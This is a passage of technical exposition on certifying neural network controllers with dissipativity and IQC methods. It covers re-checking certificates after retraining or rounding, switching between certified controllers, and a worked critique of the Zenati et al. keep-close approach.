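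Even for disturbances of finite energy, dropping the term −|e|² from the supply rate gives a better peak bound than the gain certificate does. The condition becomes V̇ ≤ d², which holds for p = 1 and gives |x(T)| ≤ ‖d‖.

| What is known about the disturbance | What the certificate limits | Bound from rest |
|---|---|---|
| size ‖d‖ | size of x | 2‖d‖ |
| size ‖d‖ | largest value of \|x\| | ‖d‖ |
| largest value d̄ | largest value of \|x\| | 2d̄ |

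All three bounds are the smallest possible for this loop. None of them replaces the others.

The certificate also does not cover signals left out of e. With e = x, the controller u = −3x gives the plant without uncertainty a gain of 0.5, but the requirement does not include the energy of the control input. Adding u to e raises the certified gain to 0.5√10 ≈ 1.58, and the certificate then limits the combined energy of both signals. A hard limit on an angle or a force requires an invariant set in which the limit holds, as in the local certificates.

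The certificate does not guarantee any level of training reward, so a certified controller can earn a low reward in training or in conditions not sampled in training. If part of the reward is quadratic, such as a penalty on force, the engineer can include it in e, but other goals still need testing.

### New weights need a new check

A certificate applies only to the weights it was computed for, so it does not cover the controller after further training, pruning or rounding to fewer bits. For instance, the loop with u = −3x + tanh(x) has a gain of exactly 2. If rounding changes the 3 to 2.99, the gain becomes 1/0.49 ≈ 2.04, and a certified bound of 2 no longer holds. Any coefficient down to about 2.98 would meet a looser requirement of 2.1.

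The new check can start with the old P and multipliers. If the largest eigenvalue of the matrix is not positive, the old certificate still works and no SDP needs to be solved. Otherwise the solver can search for another certificate, as during training.

A controller that keeps learning during operation needs more than a certificate for each version, because switching between certified controllers can destabilise the loop, as switching the stiffness did for the damped spring. The loop stays dissipative if all the certificates share one P and the switch leaves the controller's memory unchanged, because V then satisfies the same inequality before and after the switch. If a plant block has memory, the certificates must also share the plant multiplier λ.

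### Keeping the network close to a verified loop

Another approach compares the neural network's loop with a reference loop that engineers already trust. Zenati, Aouf and colleagues (2022) bound the difference between the two loops' outputs in *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach*. Both loops start from the same state, so the difference starts at zero whatever that state is.

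Let π be the network, π* the reference controller, and y and ŷ the outputs of their loops. The two commands differ by

π(y) − π*(ŷ) = [π(y) − π(ŷ)] + [π(ŷ) − π*(ŷ)].

By the mean value theorem, the first bracket equals a matrix of the network's partial derivatives times y − ŷ. The second bracket is the imitation error, which training is meant to make small. Zenati and colleagues treat the derivatives as varying parameters with known ranges, and describe the imitation error and the plant's uncertainty with IQCs.

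Take the plant ẋ = x + u, the reference controller −3x and the network −3x + 0.2 tanh(x). The network's slope lies between −3 and −2.8, and the imitation error is at most 0.2|x̂|, where x̂ is the state of the reference loop. The difference ζ = x − x̂ then decays at a rate of at least 1.8 while the imitation error drives it, so

‖ζ‖ ≤ (0.2/1.8)‖x̂‖ ≈ 0.11‖x̂‖.

In general the matrix inequality gives a number γ with ‖y − ŷ‖ ≤ γ√(‖y‖² + ‖ŷ‖²). For γ < 1, the triangle inequality turns this into

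‖y − ŷ‖ ≤ (2γ/(1 − γ))‖ŷ‖.

A second theorem uses the same energies to bound the largest difference at any moment. This bound has the drawback described above when the reference output never dies away.

For a simulated robot arm with one joint, Zenati and colleagues report γ = 0.05669, which limits the difference to 12% of the size of the reference output. In two simulated runs, the ratio that γ bounds peaked at about 0.045 and 0.051. Both peaks are below γ, which is encouraging, but the printed derivation has gaps. It replaces −10 sin(θ) with −9θ + 10(θ − sin(θ)), where the first coefficient should be −10, so the analysed arm differs from the simulated one. It also bounds the magnitude of the imitation error by 0.2, which would permit a constant error with infinite energy. The result needs an error that shrinks with the reference output.

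Their other test is a simulated Mars landing, in which a network with three hidden layers of 40 neurons imitates the Apollo lander's guidance method. Since the analysis uses only the network's derivatives, the size of the matrix inequality does not depend on the number of neurons. But the network has six inputs and three outputs, so it has 18 partial derivatives, and testing every combination of their limits would require up to 262,144 matrices.

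The keep-close bound still applies to a retrained network, without a new SDP, if the network's derivatives and imitation error stay within the ranges used in the analysis. Someone must still prove that they do over the whole region in which the system operates. Zenati and colleagues read the bounds on the imitation error from plots, which are weaker evidence than interval bounds or verification programs that can enclose a network's output and derivatives.
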